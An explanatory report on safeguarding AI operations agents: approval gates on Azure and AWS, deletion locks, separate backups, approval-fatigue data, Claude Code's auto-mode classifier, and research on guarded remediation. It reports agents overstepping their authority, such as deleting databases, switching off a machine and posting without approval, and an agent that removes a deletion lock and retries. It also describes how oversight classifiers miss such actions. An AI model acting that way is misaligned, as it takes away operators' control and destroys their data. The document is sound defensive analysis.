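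A DNS mistake may keep affecting customers after it is corrected, because other computers store DNS answers for a set time. Suppose the shop's answers last an hour, and the agent publishes a wrong address that an engineer corrects after five minutes. If the stored answers expire evenly over time, about one in twelve computers fetches the wrong address during those five minutes and may keep using it for up to an hour. With a five-minute lifetime, nearly all active computers would fetch the wrong address, but all would recover within five minutes of the correction.

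Firewall mistakes can be harder to notice. A rule that blocks too much stops something from working, but one that allows too much can let an attacker connect without causing any visible failure. In Takayama's test, AWS DevOps Agent couldn't carry out `authorize_security_group_ingress`, a firewall operation that permits incoming connections. The operation could have reconnected the application to its database, but with the wrong address range it could also have opened the database to the whole internet.

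An agent without permission to make these changes can still compare the current rules with last week's, identify the missing one and write the exact command to restore it. The outage then lasts until an engineer checks and runs the command, which may take only a minute or two for a single missing rule once the engineer is at a computer.

### Protections that hold whoever acts

Some safeguards work the same way whether an agent, an engineer or an intruder sends the command.

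**Delayed deletion** makes a resource unavailable at once but erases it later. Railway extended this kind of soft delete to its API after the PocketOS incident. Replit's support staff can recover a production database for seven days after its removal. Neither company's version can restore rows deleted from a running database. The agent must not be able to shorten the delay or erase the retained copy.

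**Deletion locks** block a deletion until someone removes the lock. Grigorev now has one in Terraform and another in AWS. He acknowledges that anyone with enough access can switch them off from the command line, so they mainly prevent accidents. An agent that tries to delete a locked database may read the error message, remove the lock and try again. The Terraform lock is particularly easy to remove because it is a line in a text file that a coding agent may be allowed to edit.

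A lock protects better if the agent has no permission to remove it. Azure's Contributor role can manage a database but can't remove a lock from it. Azure SRE Agent checks for locks before it changes anything, and it can't modify a resource that has a read-only lock, whichever mode the agent is in. A read-only lock may also block an urgent repair, because the agent can't add capacity to a locked service. A lock that prevents only deletion avoids this problem, but neither kind of lock protects the rows inside the database.

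**Backups under a separate account** protect against an agent that has gained full control of production. The backup account has its own administrators and credentials, and it collects copies from production. Production has no permission to delete those copies, so even an agent that grants itself every role there can't delete them. The backup account must be able to read the live data, which makes it a target for thieves, and the agent shouldn't have an identity there.

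Grigorev's new backups are separate from the database and from Terraform, so another `terraform destroy` shouldn't remove them. But he kept everything in one AWS account, and an agent with enough permissions there could still delete both the database and the backups. He told Rootly that he would use separate accounts if he had a team for each service, but he didn't want the extra work for a one-person project.

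Separate backups also need several versions, because if an agent damages the shop's orders and nobody notices, the next copy will contain the damage. They need to be recent, too. DataTalks.Club made its nightly backup at 2 a.m. and lost its database at about 11 p.m., so the latest backup was 21 hours old. A shop that can't risk losing 21 hours of orders has to copy changes throughout the day and keep the earlier versions where its agent can't delete them.

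## Human approval and its limits

Deletion locks and separate backups limit the damage from an agent's mistake. An approval gate can prevent the mistake, but only if the approver reads the request and has enough information to recognise a bad action.

### One rollback on Azure

Suppose the online shop runs on Azure, and the agent tries to roll back the 02:58 release that cut checkout to 5 database connections. The agent's permissions determine whether it can change checkout, and its run mode determines whether it needs a person's approval first.

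If the shop chose the "Privileged" permission level, the agent can make the rollback under its own identity. In Review mode, it posts the proposed rollback with "Approve" and "Deny" buttons. Only someone with the SRE Agent Administrator role can approve it, according to Microsoft's *Run modes*. In Autonomous mode, the agent makes the rollback immediately and reports what it did.

If the organization chose "Reader" permissions, the agent has to borrow an administrator's permissions for the rollback, even in Autonomous mode. The button is then labeled "Grant permissions" instead. The request shows the scope of the borrowed permissions, and Microsoft gives `management.azure.com` as an example. Because that address is used to manage nearly everything on Azure, the administrator learns little from it about what the agent will change.

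A new agent starts in Review mode, but incident response plans and scheduled tasks default to Autonomous. A team that accepts every default may therefore have an agent that asks for approval in a chat but acts without it when an alert arrives. Review mode also covers only operations on Azure infrastructure. The agent can still send an email or post in Teams without approval, and the Meta incident began with an unapproved post.

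In an August 2026 post, Microsoft described a stricter boundary for production, in which the agent can read freely, needs approval for every write, and may not delete anything. This conflicts with the Autonomous mode in its June documentation. The August post is newer, so it is the better guide to Microsoft's current practice. But Microsoft didn't announce removing Autonomous mode, and the same post describes letting the agent take low-risk actions unattended. Customers who want every write to require approval can select Review on each response plan and scheduled task.

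### The same rollback on AWS

A customer who lets AWS DevOps Agent change resources has to register a role for those changes. Takayama quotes AWS's guide, which calls this role a "ceiling", since AWS narrows it for each approved action. The rollback goes like this:

1. An operator asks the agent to carry out its plan.
2. The agent requests approval to update checkout, and its execution pauses.
3. The operator approves, and AWS issues temporary credentials with a session policy, which lists the approved operation and the resource it applies to.
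4. The agent updates checkout with those credentials.

AWS permits only what both policies allow:

permitted actions = role's permissions ∩ session policy

If the agent tried to stop the warehouse system with the same credentials, AWS would deny the request, even though the role allows it. If the shop had written a narrower role that didn't allow updates to checkout, the rollback would fail despite the operator's approval.

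Takayama's agent couldn't restore the firewall rule because AWS builds session policies only from its own list of supported operations. Even if the operator approves, the agent refuses to attach roles to new servers or change permissions boundaries, which cap what a role can do, just as it refuses deletions. These refusals also protect the shop when a tired operator approves something they shouldn't.

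An operator can still approve too much. AWS gives "Approve Exact" and "Approve Broader" as examples of button text. The broader option presumably saves some later prompts but makes the session policy less precise.

A Privileged agent on Azure holds its permissions all the time, so a command that the gate doesn't intercept can succeed, as happened when Microsoft's agent switched off the virtual machine. But on AWS, the agent has no credentials for the change until someone approves it. AWS's *What's new* says that code the agent writes during an investigation runs in an isolated environment limited to read-only operations, so the agent can't avoid the gate by writing a script there.

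AWS records each approval and action under the approving operator's name. AWS's *Document history* lists no change to the approval rule up to 11 November 2026.

### What the approver needs to see

In Microsoft's sample request, the agent reports that a production app is slow because of high memory use, proposes a restart and warns of 30 to 60 seconds of downtime. The request doesn't show how old the memory reading is or what will happen if the app fails to restart. The approver has to repeat the investigation or trust the agent, and automation bias makes trust more likely.

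Suppose one of checkout's ten replicas has a memory leak. The table shows two requests for the same restart.

| | Poor request | Good request |
|---|---|---|
| Exact command | "Restart checkout" | Evict pod `checkout-x2k7p` through the Eviction API |
| Target | Not given | One of checkout's ten replicas |
| Environment | Not given | Production |
| Evidence and its age | "Memory use is high" | At 03:46, one minute ago, memory was at 94% and had been rising since 01:30. The other nine replicas were below 45%. No release since Tuesday. |
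| Expected effect | "Brief downtime" | No downtime. Nine replicas can handle 90 requests a second, and 30 are arriving. |
| Way back | Not given | A restart can't be undone. A separate program saved the memory dump at 03:44. If the replacement isn't ready by 03:51, the agent will stop and page the engineer. |

The poor request is also dangerous, because an agent that takes it literally will restart all ten replicas.

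The gate's software should fill in the command, target and environment from the pending action. If the agent writes them, it may describe one command while the gate releases another. The evidence should link to the original graph or log so that the approver doesn't have to rely on the agent's account of it.

An approver who sees the exact command may still not know what it will do. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a case in which a user asked a coding agent to run a deployment tool, and the tool also replaced the application's source code with a comment. In another case, a command for updating a database also dropped three tables. Both times, the agent ran exactly what the user had requested, and Claude Code's automatic reviewer allowed it.

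The paper's system gives an automated approver a short report of a command's effects. In the database case, the report showed the database shrinking from 32 KB to 20 KB, which was enough reason to block the command. The agent then backed up the database and ran only the part of the command that the user needed. The median report was 0.9 KB, or about 150 words, compared with 62.5 KB, or closer to 10,000 words, for the raw record. An engineer would have time to read the report during an outage, but not the raw record.

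### Approval fatigue and the 93% figure

People who answer many similar requests gradually stop examining them, which is called approval fatigue. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts the figure at 97%.

Neither figure shows how carefully people read the prompts. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 10 are dangerous. A perfect reviewer rejects those 10 and approves the other 990, an approval rate of 99%. A careless reviewer might approve all 10 and reject 70 harmless requests, a rate of 93%. To judge the reviewers, we need to know how many of the dangerous requests they approved. The figures also come from coding work, where many prompts concern routine commands, so we can't infer from them how often engineers approve production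 restarts.

Anthropic later measured this more directly with 1,053 professional testers hired for a coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands shown early in a session, but about 5% of those shown after 50 or more prompts.

This is good evidence that attention falls, but the 13.6% probably understates how well an on-call engineer would do. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so a mistake couldn't hurt their own systems. An engineer who gets three requests a night about a service they know is also likely to review each one more carefully than a tester on the 51st prompt.

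Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. If an operations agent asks for approval of every trivial command, its team may turn off the checks too, and then nobody will review the dangerous commands.

Users examine some requests more closely than others. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some plan rejections probably have nothing to do with safety, since a developer may just want the code written differently.

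### How Claude Code's auto mode classifies actions

In auto mode, a second AI model reviews Claude Code's actions in place of the user. Anthropic sorts them by how much harm they could do:

- **Actions that can't change anything**, such as reading or searching files, run without review. So do commands that the user has allowed with a narrow rule.
- **Edits to files inside the current project** also run without review, because developers can inspect and reverse them through version control.
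- **Everything else**, including shell commands and calls to outside services, goes to the classifier.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. The agent's explanations therefore can't influence the classifier's decision, and text planted in a log doesn't reach it. But the classifier also can't check where a target came from. If the agent tries to delete "job abc123", the classifier can't determine whether the agent found that name in a query or made it up. This would be a serious gap for an operations agent, which usually chooses its targets from telemetry.

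A fast filter first gives a yes-or-no answer and errs on the side of blocking. If it flags an action, the model reviews the action again, this time with reasoning. Anthropic measured the errors on three sets of actions.

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real) | Overeager actions missed (52 real) | Attempts to send data out missed (1,000 synthetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
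| Both steps | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The slower step reduces false alarms from 85 to 4 per 1,000 harmless actions, but lets more dangerous actions through. An overeager action here means one where the agent tried to help but went beyond what the user had authorised, as happened at PocketOS. The 17% figure is based on only 52 examples, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

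In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) tested whether guard models can make this distinction. On 24 pairs of cases where the right verdict depended on authorisation, three models judged both cases correctly in 4, 20 and 23 pairs. The models differed so much that a team would have to test its own guard.

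In the experiment with the testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. The testers rejected only 6 of the 116 it allowed, so adding their review would have raised the share blocked to just under 90%. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, at the level of a damaged production system, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those under auto mode. But users choose their mode, so people who approve manually may be doing riskier work.

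An independent test gave a much worse result. According to Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, auto mode missed 81% of the risky actions in 128 deliberately ambiguous DevOps scenarios, partly because many of those actions were file edits that skipped the classifier. This is a second-hand account of a hard test, so the figure doesn't predict everyday performance. The gap is still plausible because many teams keep firewall rules and server settings in project files, and an automatic release can apply an edited file to production.

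If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks the user. When it is running without a user, it stops. By 12 November, interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Although its testers did so badly, this recommendation makes sense if the reviewer gets few requests and each one contains good evidence.

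### Approving a step, a plan or a class of actions

Suppose the shop's agent needs 12 write actions to repair a large fault, and an engineer takes two minutes to review each. Approving every step adds 24 minutes to the outage. The engineer can stop the repair after any step, but reviews each one in isolation and may miss that the fourth and ninth together would take down the database.

Approving the whole plan lets the engineer see how the steps fit together in one longer review. But an agent can change its plan between any two steps, and Microsoft warns that if people approve only the plan, everything after it runs unchecked. Software can reduce this risk by comparing each action with the approved list and stopping the agent when the operation or target differs. The engineer also needs to set a condition for continuing, such as an error rate below 1%, because a step that made sense in the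 plan may be harmful if the previous one failed.

A rule that approves a class of actions in advance removes the wait for a human, which is useful at night, but it will also apply to situations that nobody considered when writing it. Microsoft's *Tool access policies* describes how customers can write "allow", "ask" or "deny" rules for the Azure agent, matched against a tool's name and its command. One of its examples allows `kubectl rollout *`, which covers undoing a bad release but also restarting every pod of an application.

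These rules also interact in ways that an administrator might not expect:

- An "allow" rule takes priority over an "ask" rule, even in Review mode.
- In Autonomous mode, the agent treats "ask" as approval.
- Any user can add an "allow" rule for a single conversation, though it can't override a "deny" rule.
- A hook, which is a custom check that only an administrator can create, can override a "deny" rule.

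A junior engineer who can't approve an action might therefore be able to add a rule that makes approval unnecessary. Microsoft's description of the roles doesn't rule this out, so customers should test for this before relying on the approval requirement.

Teams often use their past approvals to decide which classes to approve. Microsoft suggests using Review mode for two to four weeks, then switching the patterns that people consistently approve to Autonomous. *Hedwig* (2026), a design for coding agents, automates a similar step. In its evaluation, it treated a simulated user's 95% approval rate as a sign that the user wanted fewer check-ins, and relaxed them for low-risk plans. Changes to security-sensitive files still required review.

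Approval fatigue also produces a high approval rate, so if a team uses that rate to decide when to stop reviewing, careless review gives the agent more freedom. Before a team stops reviewing a class of actions, it should check how the approved ones turned out, including whether the fault came back. Some classes should probably still require approval, even when past actions have gone well. Microsoft's *Set autonomy boundaries and human control points* names changes in production, operations on secrets, and changes to access roles, network rules and release pipelines.

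### Scoring the operation, target and evidence together

Microsoft argues that no policy can judge an action from the command alone, because the same restart may be routine on one machine and catastrophic on another. It proposes a guard, independent of the agent's reasoning, that jointly scores what the action does, what it affects, and whether the evidence for it is current and corroborated. The examples below apply this rule.

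| Operation | Target | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart | Disposable test machine | A current check shows that it isn't responding | Goes ahead |
| Restart | Payments database | A current check shows that it isn't responding | Waits for a person |
| Switch off | Disposable test machine | Two of five safety checks are missing | Waits for a person |

In this scheme, an agent can act without human approval only if it has enough evidence and the target isn't critical. If the guard averaged the three scores instead, an agent with high confidence in its diagnosis could restart the payments database without approval.

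Claude Code has added a similar small check. Before a command that could discard unsaved work runs, the classifier now receives information on whether the project contains any.

The hard part is giving the guard reliable inputs. A machine labelled "test" may since have become part of production. An attacker may have written both of two log entries that seem to corroborate each other. If the guard relies on the agent's summary of the evidence, it will inherit the agent's mistakes, so it needs to query the monitoring system directly.

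Microsoft says it is still building this layer, which is the least settled part of its design. The proposal is a good description of what a guard should consider, but Microsoft hasn't published error rates, so there is no evidence yet of how well a guard can weigh these things.

### Separating the requester from the approver

Separation of duties means no one can both request and authorise a risky action. A second person may notice a mistake that the requester is too committed to see, and an attacker who takes over one account can't approve their own request. Amazon's peer review for production access follows the same idea.

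Microsoft divides the Azure agent's users into three roles. Readers can only view its work, Standard Users can chat with it and request actions, and Administrators can approve those actions. In one example from Microsoft, a junior engineer asks why an application can't connect, and the agent finds an invalid connection setting. The engineer asks for a fix, and the agent drafts one. After an Administrator approves it, the agent applies the fix and restarts the application.

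The roles don't guarantee that two people are involved. An Administrator can also chat with the agent, and so can both request a change and approve it. In Microsoft's example, the junior engineer has permission to change the application directly and could make the same fix by hand without asking anyone. A company that wants a second reviewer for every production change has to require one for manual changes as well.

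Separate roles can also leave the on-call engineer without the authority to approve a fix. Microsoft recommends the Standard User role for first responders and the Administrator role for managers, cloud administrators and incident commanders. If the shop follows this advice, an engineer who understands the fault may have to wake a manager who doesn't understand it to get approval. The shop could instead make the on-call engineer an Administrator for the shift. The agent would then count as the requester and the engineer as the approver, which is a weaker check than having two people but much faster.

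### When nobody answers

In the shop's incident, the queue at checkout grows by 5 requests every second from 02:58. Suppose the agent proposes the rollback at 03:03.

| Approval arrives | Requests waiting | Delay for a new request |
|---|---|---|
| 03:03, immediately | 1,500 | 1 minute |
| 03:13, after the engineer wakes up | 4,500 | 3 minutes |
| 03:28, after the engineer also wakes a manager | 9,000 | 6 minutes |

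These figures assume that customers wait patiently. In practice most would give up, and the shop would lose their orders.

If an engineer doesn't answer an approval request within a few minutes, the agent should send it to a second person rather than treat silence as approval. Treating silence as approval would let actions through while the engineer was asleep, when a mistake would take longest to notice. If each person answers within ten minutes nine times out of ten, and their absences are unrelated, at least one of them will answer 99 times out of 100. The figure is lower if both depend on the same phone network or are at the same company event.

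Requests also need an expiry time. Suppose nobody responds, and at 04:00 a developer in another time zone notices the fault and releases a fix. At 04:30 the engineer wakes up, sees the agent's request and approves it, and the rollback removes the fix. If the request had expired after ten minutes, the agent would have had to test checkout again and would have found it working.

While the agent waits for approval, it can keep collecting evidence and save logs that might otherwise disappear. The team can also decide in advance on one small action for this situation, such as draining a single faulty replica. If the agent runs out of permitted actions, it should leave the system as it is and keep paging people.

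The outage that prompted the approval request could also have taken down the team's chat or login service, so the request may not arrive. The agent should then page the engineer by phone through a separate provider, and the engineer needs a way to make the change without the agent.

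## Automated checks, rehearsal and undo

If nobody answers the pager, software can do some of the checking an engineer would have done. Researchers have built agents that separate reading from writing, test a repair in a copy of the system first, treat waiting as an option, or undo a repair that makes things worse. AWS also sells a rule checker that sits between an agent and its tools.

A faulty repair shows what each of these safeguards can catch. During a sale, the online shop's checkout receives 90 requests a second. Its ten replicas can together handle 100, but customers notice the delay. The agent correctly decides to double the replicas to 20, but its command sets the number to 2. Kubernetes accepts the command because 2 is a valid number. A disruption budget doesn't help, since Kubernetes removes the surplus replicas without using the Eviction API. The two remaining replicas can handle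 20 requests a second, so the queue grows by 70 every second.

### Separating reading from writing

*AOI* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides an operations agent into parts with different permissions. An Observer plans the investigation but can't run commands. It sends a Probe to read logs and settings, and an Executor to make changes. The Executor can run only commands that match one of 47 approved patterns, and it can check the system once more before it acts. The Observer sees only what a Compressor has shortened from the Probe's and Executor's findings. The loop repeats until the Observer submits an answer, up to a limit of 15 times.

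This design would stop the agent from scaling checkout while it was still investigating, because the Probe can't change anything. But the shop's mistake comes later, when the Executor writes the command. A pattern that permits scaling will accept both 2 and 20 unless it also restricts the number. Leaving scaling off the list would prevent the agent from fixing a service with zero replicas, which is one of the faults in AOI's tests. The Executor's extra look would show ten busy replicas, but the model would still have to infer that 2 makes no sense.

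Yang and colleagues tested AOI on AIOpsLab, a benchmark that plants faults in three applications running on Kubernetes. They compared it with Stratus, the operations agent from the SREGym tests, and ran both on the same small language model, Qwen3-14B.

| Tasks solved | Stratus | AOI |
|---|---|---|
| All 86 tasks, at least once in five runs | 41.9% | 66.3% |
| All 86 tasks, average run | 22.1% | 38.6% |
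| 13 repair tasks, at least once in five runs | 15.4% | 46.2% |
| 13 repair tasks, average run | 15.4% | 23.1% |

The average run is a better guide to production use than the headline figure of 66.3%, because an agent that needs five attempts at a repair has already changed a live system four times. AOI completed 3 of the 13 repairs in an average run, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, running in a simpler agent, completed 10 in its single run. On this benchmark, using a stronger model improved repairs more than the division of labour did.

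AOI solved exactly three repairs in every run, but six different ones across all runs, so it can't have solved the same three each time. This weakens Yang and colleagues' suggestion that more attempts won't help with repairs. They also credit the separation with preventing damage, but they report only success rates, and AOI differs from Stratus in memory and compression as well. The case for the separation rests mostly on the design, since a component without write permission can't write.

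### Rehearsing a repair in a copy

A rehearsal could expose the wrong number before it affects customers. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (Cai, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents GuardedAct, which tries each proposed repair in a simplified copy of the system. The language model must choose from five kinds of action: restarting a service, draining it, shifting its traffic, limiting its request rate or rolling back its configuration. The copy consists of small stand-in programs, connected like the real services, that replay the last five minutes of telemetry. GuardedAct applies the repair to one of these programs and follows the effects for 60 simulated seconds.

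It then estimates the blast radius from every service within three steps of the target:

blast radius = sum of (traffic weight × share of the rehearsal spent degraded)

The weight runs from 0 to 1. A service counts as degraded while its 99th-percentile response time (the time within which 99% of requests finish) is more than 50% above its earlier level, or its error rate is up by more than 5 percentage points. If a repair degrades checkout (weight 1) for the whole rehearsal and the warehouse (weight 0.4) for half of it, the blast radius is 1 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 1.2.

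A second formula decides whether the repair may go ahead:

rollback confidence = 1 − (blast radius ÷ largest blast radius among the proposals) × (1 − reversibility)

Cai and colleagues calibrated reversibility scores on 30 hand-labelled recoveries. A configuration rollback scores 0.90, limiting requests 0.45, shifting traffic 0.30, draining 0.20 and a restart 0.10. By default, GuardedAct carries out repairs that score at least 0.6 and passes the rest to a person.

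This formula has a serious flaw. The fraction is never more than 1, so the score can't fall below the reversibility. A configuration rollback therefore always scores at least 0.90 and is never sent to a person, even if the rehearsal predicts that it will take down the whole shop.

The score also depends on what else the model proposed. If a restart has a blast radius of 0.4 and the only other proposal has 0.5, the restart scores 0.28 and waits for a person. If the model also proposes an action with a blast radius of 2, the same restart scores 0.82 and goes ahead, although it is no safer. Dividing the blast radius by a fixed maximum would avoid this.

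Neither the shop's scaling command nor the correct change to 20 would reach the rehearsal, because scaling isn't one of the five actions. If the shop added scaling, the rehearsal should show checkout falling behind within seconds, as long as the stand-in program models how much a replica can handle. But a team could reasonably give scaling a reversibility of 0.90, since anyone can change the number back, and GuardedAct's gate would then let the change through despite the rehearsal's result.

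Cai and colleagues planted five faults in a demonstration social network with 30 pods and repeated each 100 times.

| | Model acts directly | Fixed runbook | Five actions, no rehearsal | GuardedAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovered within 5 minutes | 64.0% | 66.0% | 78.0% | 87.4% |
| Unaffected services that the repair degraded | 25.6% | 19.8% | 14.2% | 5.2% |
| Average recovery time | 59.6 s | 60.0 s | 52.6 s | 61.4 s |
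| Actions passed to a person | 0% | 0% | 0% | 35% |

Restricting the model to five actions produced more than half of the reduction in damage relative to letting it act directly. A team can do that without building a copy of anything. GuardedAct also passed 35% of its actions to people, help that its competitors didn't have. Cai and colleagues don't explain what those people did, and the average recovery time of 61 seconds is hardly long enough to wake an on-call engineer.

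When the researchers raised the threshold from 0.3 to 0.9, the harm rate fell from 12% to below 2%, but the share of actions sent to people rose from 5% to 80% and recovery fell from 94% to 65%.

### Waiting and escalating as actions

Sometimes it is best not to attempt a repair. A slow service may recover by itself, and a needless restart would only reduce capacity. In *Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems*, Dai, Yan and colleagues (2026) therefore let their agent wait for more evidence, pass the incident to a person or deliberately do nothing, in addition to its 12 repairs.

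The agent learns a policy, meaning a rule for choosing an action in each situation. Training looks for the policy that does the following:

maximise E[Σ γᵗ rₜ], subject to E[Σ γᵗ cₜ] ≤ ε

E is the expected value, t counts the steps and γ makes later steps count less. The reward r is 1 for a resolved incident, 0 for a partial repair or a handover, and negative for a wrong repair, meaning one that fails or makes things worse. The term c counts wrong repairs, and ε is the operator's limit on them. The agent should resolve as many incidents as it can while keeping wrong repairs below, say, 10%. During training, the software raises the penalty for wrong repairs when their rate is over the limit and lowers it when the rate is under.

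The software also checks each repair, because an acceptable average can include a disastrous one. It estimates three risks: how far the effects would spread, how hard they would be to reverse, and how much five separately trained predictors disagree about the outcome. If any of these exceeds its threshold, the software rejects the repair. Unlike in GuardedAct, being easy to reverse can't make up for effects that would spread very widely. The approach resembles the guard Microsoft is building to score operation, target and evidence together.

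In one test, a network fault cut off a payment service. The fixed runbook called for a restart, which could have corrupted payments in progress and disrupted six other services. Dai and colleagues' agent rejected the restart because its irreversibility score of 0.59 was above the 0.55 threshold. The agent drained connections instead, and the incident was over in 52 seconds.

The agent chooses from a fixed list of 12 repairs and can't scale a service by a chosen amount, a limit that Dai and colleagues acknowledge. In the shop's case, it would pass the incident to a person or wait. If the shop added "scale checkout" to the list, the software would give scaling to 2 and scaling to 20 the same risk scores. It would need to estimate the risk of each number separately, which Dai and colleagues leave to future work.

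The system was trained and tested on Train Ticket, a demonstration application with 41 services, using 8,320 decisions from 1,664 planted incidents. A simulated operator made the decisions in the training data, so the agent didn't learn from real engineers.

| Method | Incidents resolved | Wrong repairs | Passed to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed runbook | 76.1% | 18.3% | 0% |
| Language model without a risk check | 72.4% | 21.4% | 0% |
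| Dai and colleagues' agent | 78.6% | 11.2% | 36.5% |

Dai and colleagues call the limit on wrong repairs a hard requirement, but when the operator set it at 10%, the agent's rate of wrong repairs was 11.2%. With the limit at 5%, the rate was 7.8%. They concede elsewhere that they offer no formal guarantee. A team that needs to stay under 10% would have to set a stricter limit and accept that nearly half of its incidents will go to people.

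If the rate covers all decisions, as in the formula, most of the fall from 18.3% to 11.2% would come from the agent acting less often than the runbook. The agent attempted a repair in at most 63.5% of cases, so at least 17.6% of its attempts would have gone wrong (11.2 ÷ 63.5), about the same as for the runbook. But competing methods that handed over about as many incidents had wrong-repair rates of 13.8% to 14.8%, compared with 11.4% for the agent, so the agent was better at choosing which incidents to hand over.

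The agent asks for help less often when the on-call team is busy, and under heavy load it referred only 2.8% of decisions to engineers. This reduces their workload but could backfire in a large outage. Engineers are often busy because something unusual is happening, and the agent is then in an unfamiliar situation too.

### Undo and retry

Stratus relies on undoing bad repairs. It has separate agents for detecting a fault, diagnosing it, repairing it and undoing the repair, and ordinary program code decides which of them works next. *STRATUS* (2025) sets a condition called transactional no-regression. Every attempt has to end with the system no worse than it was at the start:

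severity after the attempt ≤ severity before it

If a repair makes things worse, the undo agent restores the earlier state and Stratus tries something else. On benchmarks, Stratus did at least 1.5 times as well as earlier agents, and according to the paper, undo-and-retry was essential to that result.

This is the only one of the four designs that would let the shop's command run and then correct it. Suppose Stratus checks checkout's health a minute after the change, finds it much worse and orders the return to ten replicas. The eight missing replicas take two minutes to start, and by then 12,600 requests are waiting. Ten replicas have spare capacity to clear only 10 a second, so clearing the queue takes 21 minutes. If Stratus's next attempt correctly sets 20, the queue clears in about two minutes. The condition holds at the end of the attempt, but customers have had three minutes of poor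 service, and if their browsers keep resending requests, the overload may continue after the undo.

The undo also works only if nobody else is changing the same setting. If an engineer raises checkout to 15 replicas during the attempt, restoring the saved value of ten will discard the engineer's fix. It is also hard to tell whether the agent's change made things worse while other conditions are changing. If traffic jumps to 120 requests a second just after the agent sets 20 replicas, response times may rise until the new replicas are ready, and the check might undo a correct repair.

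Yang and colleagues report that, in their tests, Stratus sometimes attempted repairs too early and corrupted the system's state, which the no-regression condition is meant to prevent. They give no count, and Stratus competes with their own system. Still, an undo agent can only restore what it recorded, which may not include a damaged database.

### A network with no critical incidents

All of those results come from test systems, but *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, June 2026) describes agents that repair a live cloud network. Malik works on networking at Microsoft Azure, though the paper names the operator only as a major cloud provider. One agent sorts incoming incidents, another plans the repair, a third carries it out and a fourth checks the result and triggers a rollback if necessary. Before each action, the system works out which customers a failure would affect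 and whether enough spare equipment is available.

The agents earn autonomy one incident category at a time. They start by giving advice, then act with approval, then act with review afterward, and finally act alone. If too many repairs in a category fail, the system automatically moves them down a level for that category.

Malik reports that the agents resolve more than 90% of incidents in well-understood categories, that fewer than 5% of repairs are unnecessary, and that there have been no critical incidents. If these figures are right, the result is important, because few companies have published anything about agents that repair live systems unsupervised. But Malik doesn't say how many incidents the agents handled, over how many months, or what counts as critical.

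Readers can't judge a claim of zero critical incidents without knowing the number of actions. If n independent actions produce no critical incident, the 95% upper confidence limit on the true rate is about 3 ÷ n. That limit is 1% after 300 actions and 0.05% after 6,000. At a rate of 0.05%, a company whose agent acts 2,000 times a month would have one critical incident a month on average. A cloud provider's agents may well have acted a million times, which would make the claim very strong, but readers can't tell whether they did.

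The 90% figure has the same problem, because it covers only well-understood categories of incidents. If those make up a fifth of all incidents, the agents resolve about 18% of the total. Malik also reports that repairs take minutes instead of hours, but if people still handle all the difficult incidents, comparing the two averages overstates how much faster the agents are.

Malik explains "zero critical incidents" by saying that no potentially harmful action reached production without appropriate verification. That describes whether the checks ran. An action can pass every check and still cause an outage, so Malik needs to count outages separately. Malik also states that no unnecessary repair had an effect customers could see, but that leaves out repairs that were needed and went wrong.

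### Rules checked outside the model

A fixed rule could have caught the shop's mistake more simply than any of these systems. The rule might let the agent scale checkout only within a range of 10 to 30 replicas. Software outside the agent would compare each command with the rule and block the change to 2 replicas, whatever the agent's reasons.

AWS announced controls of this kind in *Latest AgentCore innovations help customers build, deploy, and scale production-ready AI agents* (2025). In December 2026 it added Greenlight, which helps teams write the rules and is available as a preview. According to Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026), Greenlight denies access to every tool and network destination that a team hasn't allowed. A language model drafts rules from runbooks, security standards and records of past tool calls. Before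 accepting a rule, the team can see which recorded calls the rule would have blocked.

Greenlight checks the rules with automated reasoning, which uses logic to cover every case at once instead of trying them one by one. To prove that the shop's rule never allows fewer than ten replicas, the software looks for a number n that satisfies both of these:

10 ≤ n ≤ 30 and n < 10

No number does, so the proof is complete. If someone had added an exception that permitted any number on sale days, the software would find a counterexample, such as 2 replicas on a sale day. The team could then fix the rule before an agent used it.

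AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives examples from an online retailer. Cedar, the language AWS uses to write policy rules for agents, has no loops, which makes the rules much easier to analyse than ordinary programs.

| What the analysis can prove | Example |
|---|---|
| A rule never allows anything | It permits refunds only to customers who are both "gold" and "platinum" |
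| A rule always allows an action | It permits discounts on orders of at least 100 items or fewer than 100 |
| One rule cancels another | Gold customers may have refunds under $100, but another rule forbids them refunds under $500 |
| A new version is more permissive | A ban on discounts for limited editions now covers only orders of more than 200 items, so an order for 73 gets the discount |

People easily miss mistakes like the last one, because the new version has an extra condition and looks stricter.

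Matt Garman, who runs AWS, claimed at the launch that the logic leaves an agent no way to break a specified rule, according to ITWeb's *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents*. His colleague Shawn Bice was more careful, saying that the proof holds only for the rules and system the customer has modelled and that Greenlight is one tool among several, according to Computertrends' *AWS Greenlight staví matematické zábrany kolem agentů s umělou inteligencí*.

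Bice's version is the one to plan around. A proof that checkout always has at least 10 replicas doesn't help on a day when it needs 15. If a language model translated the team's wishes into the wrong rule, the software may still prove that rule consistent. The check also covers only commands that pass through it, so an agent with another route to Kubernetes could still set the number of replicas to 2.

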